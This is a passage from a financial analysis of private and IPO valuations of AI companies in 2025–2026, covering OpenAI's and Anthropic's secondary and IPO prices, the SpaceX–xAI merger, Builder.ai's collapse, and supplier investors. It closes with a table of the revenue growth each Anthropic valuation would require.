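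The November figure is imperfect because OpenAI sold less than 1% of the company, and a few very optimistic buyers can fill a sale that small. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, reports that OpenAI first asked for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors refused, which puts a rough ceiling on what they would pay. The $1.25 trillion is a better estimate of OpenAI's value in early December than the spring's secondary price, which is out of date. OpenAI was still private in December, though the Russian report in August mentioned a possible IPO.

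In the spring, secondary buyers were offering at least twice the last round's price for Anthropic and almost no premium for OpenAI. Anthropic's price then rose much more than OpenAI's in the next round. Secondary prices had ranked the two companies correctly, but by November the secondary price for OpenAI was well below what a new investor would pay. The long queue of sellers may have held that price down, or investors may have learned good news about OpenAI over the summer. Two companies are too few to show which explanation is more common.

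### SpaceX, xAI and a failure

In February 2026 SpaceX, which makes rockets and runs a satellite internet service, acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The merger reportedly valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. xAI's shareholders received SpaceX shares instead of cash, and Musk controlled both companies. In a share exchange like this, only the ratio of the two valuations affects how the combined company is divided. xAI's shareholders got a fifth of it, and they would have got the same fifth if both valuations had been doubled.

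SpaceX listed in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion and raised $75 billion, Oreskovic reports. Its headline valuation had risen 42% since the merger, while its IPO share price was roughly 30% above the final private mark. The difference again comes mainly from new shares.

The IPO does not show whether $250 billion was a good price for xAI, because investors bought shares in SpaceX as a whole. At the offer price, SpaceX was worth about $1.7 trillion, not counting the money raised in the IPO. If investors valued the rockets and satellites at $1.5 trillion, the AI business was worth about $200 billion, less than in the merger. If they valued the rockets and satellites at $1.3 trillion, the AI business was worth about $400 billion.

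Famous, successful AI companies are not representative of AI companies as a whole. Builder.ai, a London startup that sold AI tools for building apps, had backing from Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and a headline valuation above $1 billion. In 2025 it cut its estimate of its 2024 revenue from about $220 million to about $55 million. A lender then seized most of its cash, and in May it began insolvency proceedings, from which its shareholders could expect little or nothing.

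An analyst who used the first revenue figure in this case to update an old price for revenue growth would have reached a valuation four times too high, even with correct arithmetic. Press reports about private AI companies usually give run-rate revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's reported run rate in June was $47 billion, close to the yearly pace of $46 billion implied by the figures it later filed. Outsiders could not check the reported figure in June, and the Builder.ai case shows why such a check is useful.

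### Suppliers as shareholders

Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at its IPO to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five of the seven buyers already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Amazon and Google, which both sell Anthropic computing capacity, owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the IPO.

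A supplier can rationally pay more for a share than the share is worth, because some of the money comes back as sales. Let V be the share's worth, s the part of the investment that the company spends on extra purchases from the supplier, and m the supplier's profit per dollar of sales. The supplier breaks even at a price of

V ÷ (1 − s × m)

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends half of it on chips it would not otherwise have bought, and the chipmaker keeps 50 cents of each dollar of those sales as profit. The chipmaker can then pay $133 for shares worth $100 and break even. If the AI company spends all the money on extra chips, the chipmaker can pay $200. If the AI company would have bought the same chips anyway, the investment adds no sales and the chipmaker has no reason to overpay.

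In Anthropic's IPO, the suppliers paid the same $83 as everyone else, so the orders banks had collected from ordinary investors had already tested the price. The $26 billion still helped, because Anthropic did not have to raise that money elsewhere. The formula matters more in private rounds with few other buyers. Forge's list of investors in the May round includes the memory makers Micron and SK Hynix and Samsung's venture arm, but also asset managers such as Fidelity and Baillie Gifford, which do not sell chips to Anthropic. A round led only by suppliers would deserve much more suspicion.

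Part of the $26 billion had already been promised. Google had agreed to provide up to another $20 billion under certain conditions, and its purchase of about $10 billion reduced that to $10 billion. AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and its $2.5 billion purchase counts toward that promise. Adding the earlier announcements to the IPO proceeds would count $12.5 billion twice. With staged investments, it helps to ask how much cash has arrived, at what price, and what has to happen before the rest does.

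These ties also link the companies' fortunes. Broadcom supplies equipment to Anthropic, offers to lend it money to help pay the rent, and now owns about $1 billion of its stock. If Anthropic stopped growing, Broadcom could lose sales, the money it had lent and the value of its stake at the same time. This complicates the choice of listed peers. If an analyst updates Anthropic's value from the share prices of Nvidia and Broadcom, those prices already depend partly on Anthropic's spending.

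### The case for too high and the case for too low

In *Anthropic*, a PitchBook note published soon after the May round, Rolfes (2026) summarised the position as "Quality confirmed. Price pending." and asked what the prospectus would have to show to justify $965 billion. We can estimate the revenue needed by assuming that investors want a return of 15% a year for five years, and that Anthropic will then be worth 25 times its annual profit and keep 30% of its revenue as profit. For simplicity, we also assume that it issues no more shares.

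| Valuation | Revenue needed in five years | Yearly pace when priced | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $965bn (May) | $259bn | $46bn | 41% |
| $1.5tn (IPO) | $402bn | $67bn | 43% |
| $2.2tn (December 3) | $590bn | $67bn | 54% |

The required growth is small beside what Anthropic has achieved, but few companies this size have kept it up for five years. The other assumptions matter as much. If Anthropic keeps only 20% of revenue as profit, rather than 30%, justifying the May valuation would take growth of 53% a year. Mowshowitz reports an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter. If Anthropic instead keeps 30% but issues 5% more shares every year, the required growth is 48%.

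People who think the valuations are inflated can point to Anthropic's slowing growth. Its revenue grew by about 140% from the first quarter to the second, and by 45% from the second to the third. Singh notes in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that Anthropic has committed to pay almost $901 billion for infrastructure. Zinner puts the part due in the twelve months after September at $70.7 billion, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic owes this money even if demand falls short. OpenAI's failure to get a $1.4 trillion valuation suggests that investors were becoming choosier by November.

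Anthropic's valuation can also be defended. Investors who bought in any of its last four private rounds had large gains by December, and the valuation never grew much faster than revenue. The company held $131.65 billion in cash at the end of June, according to EconoTimes, and Zinner expects it to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and the private sale. Excluding cash, the May and November valuations were about 18 or 19 times yearly revenue. That multiple is high, but it can be reasonable for a business whose sales rose 45% in one quarter.

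There is strong evidence that Anthropic's private prices were too low as estimates of what its shares would soon sell for, and moderate evidence that OpenAI's were. It is still unclear whether the payoffs will justify those prices, and people were most likely to remember rising prices at the best-known companies. Anthropic's May price would look too high only if its shares fell by half from their early December level. In the first week of trading, they fell by about a quarter from the first day's close.
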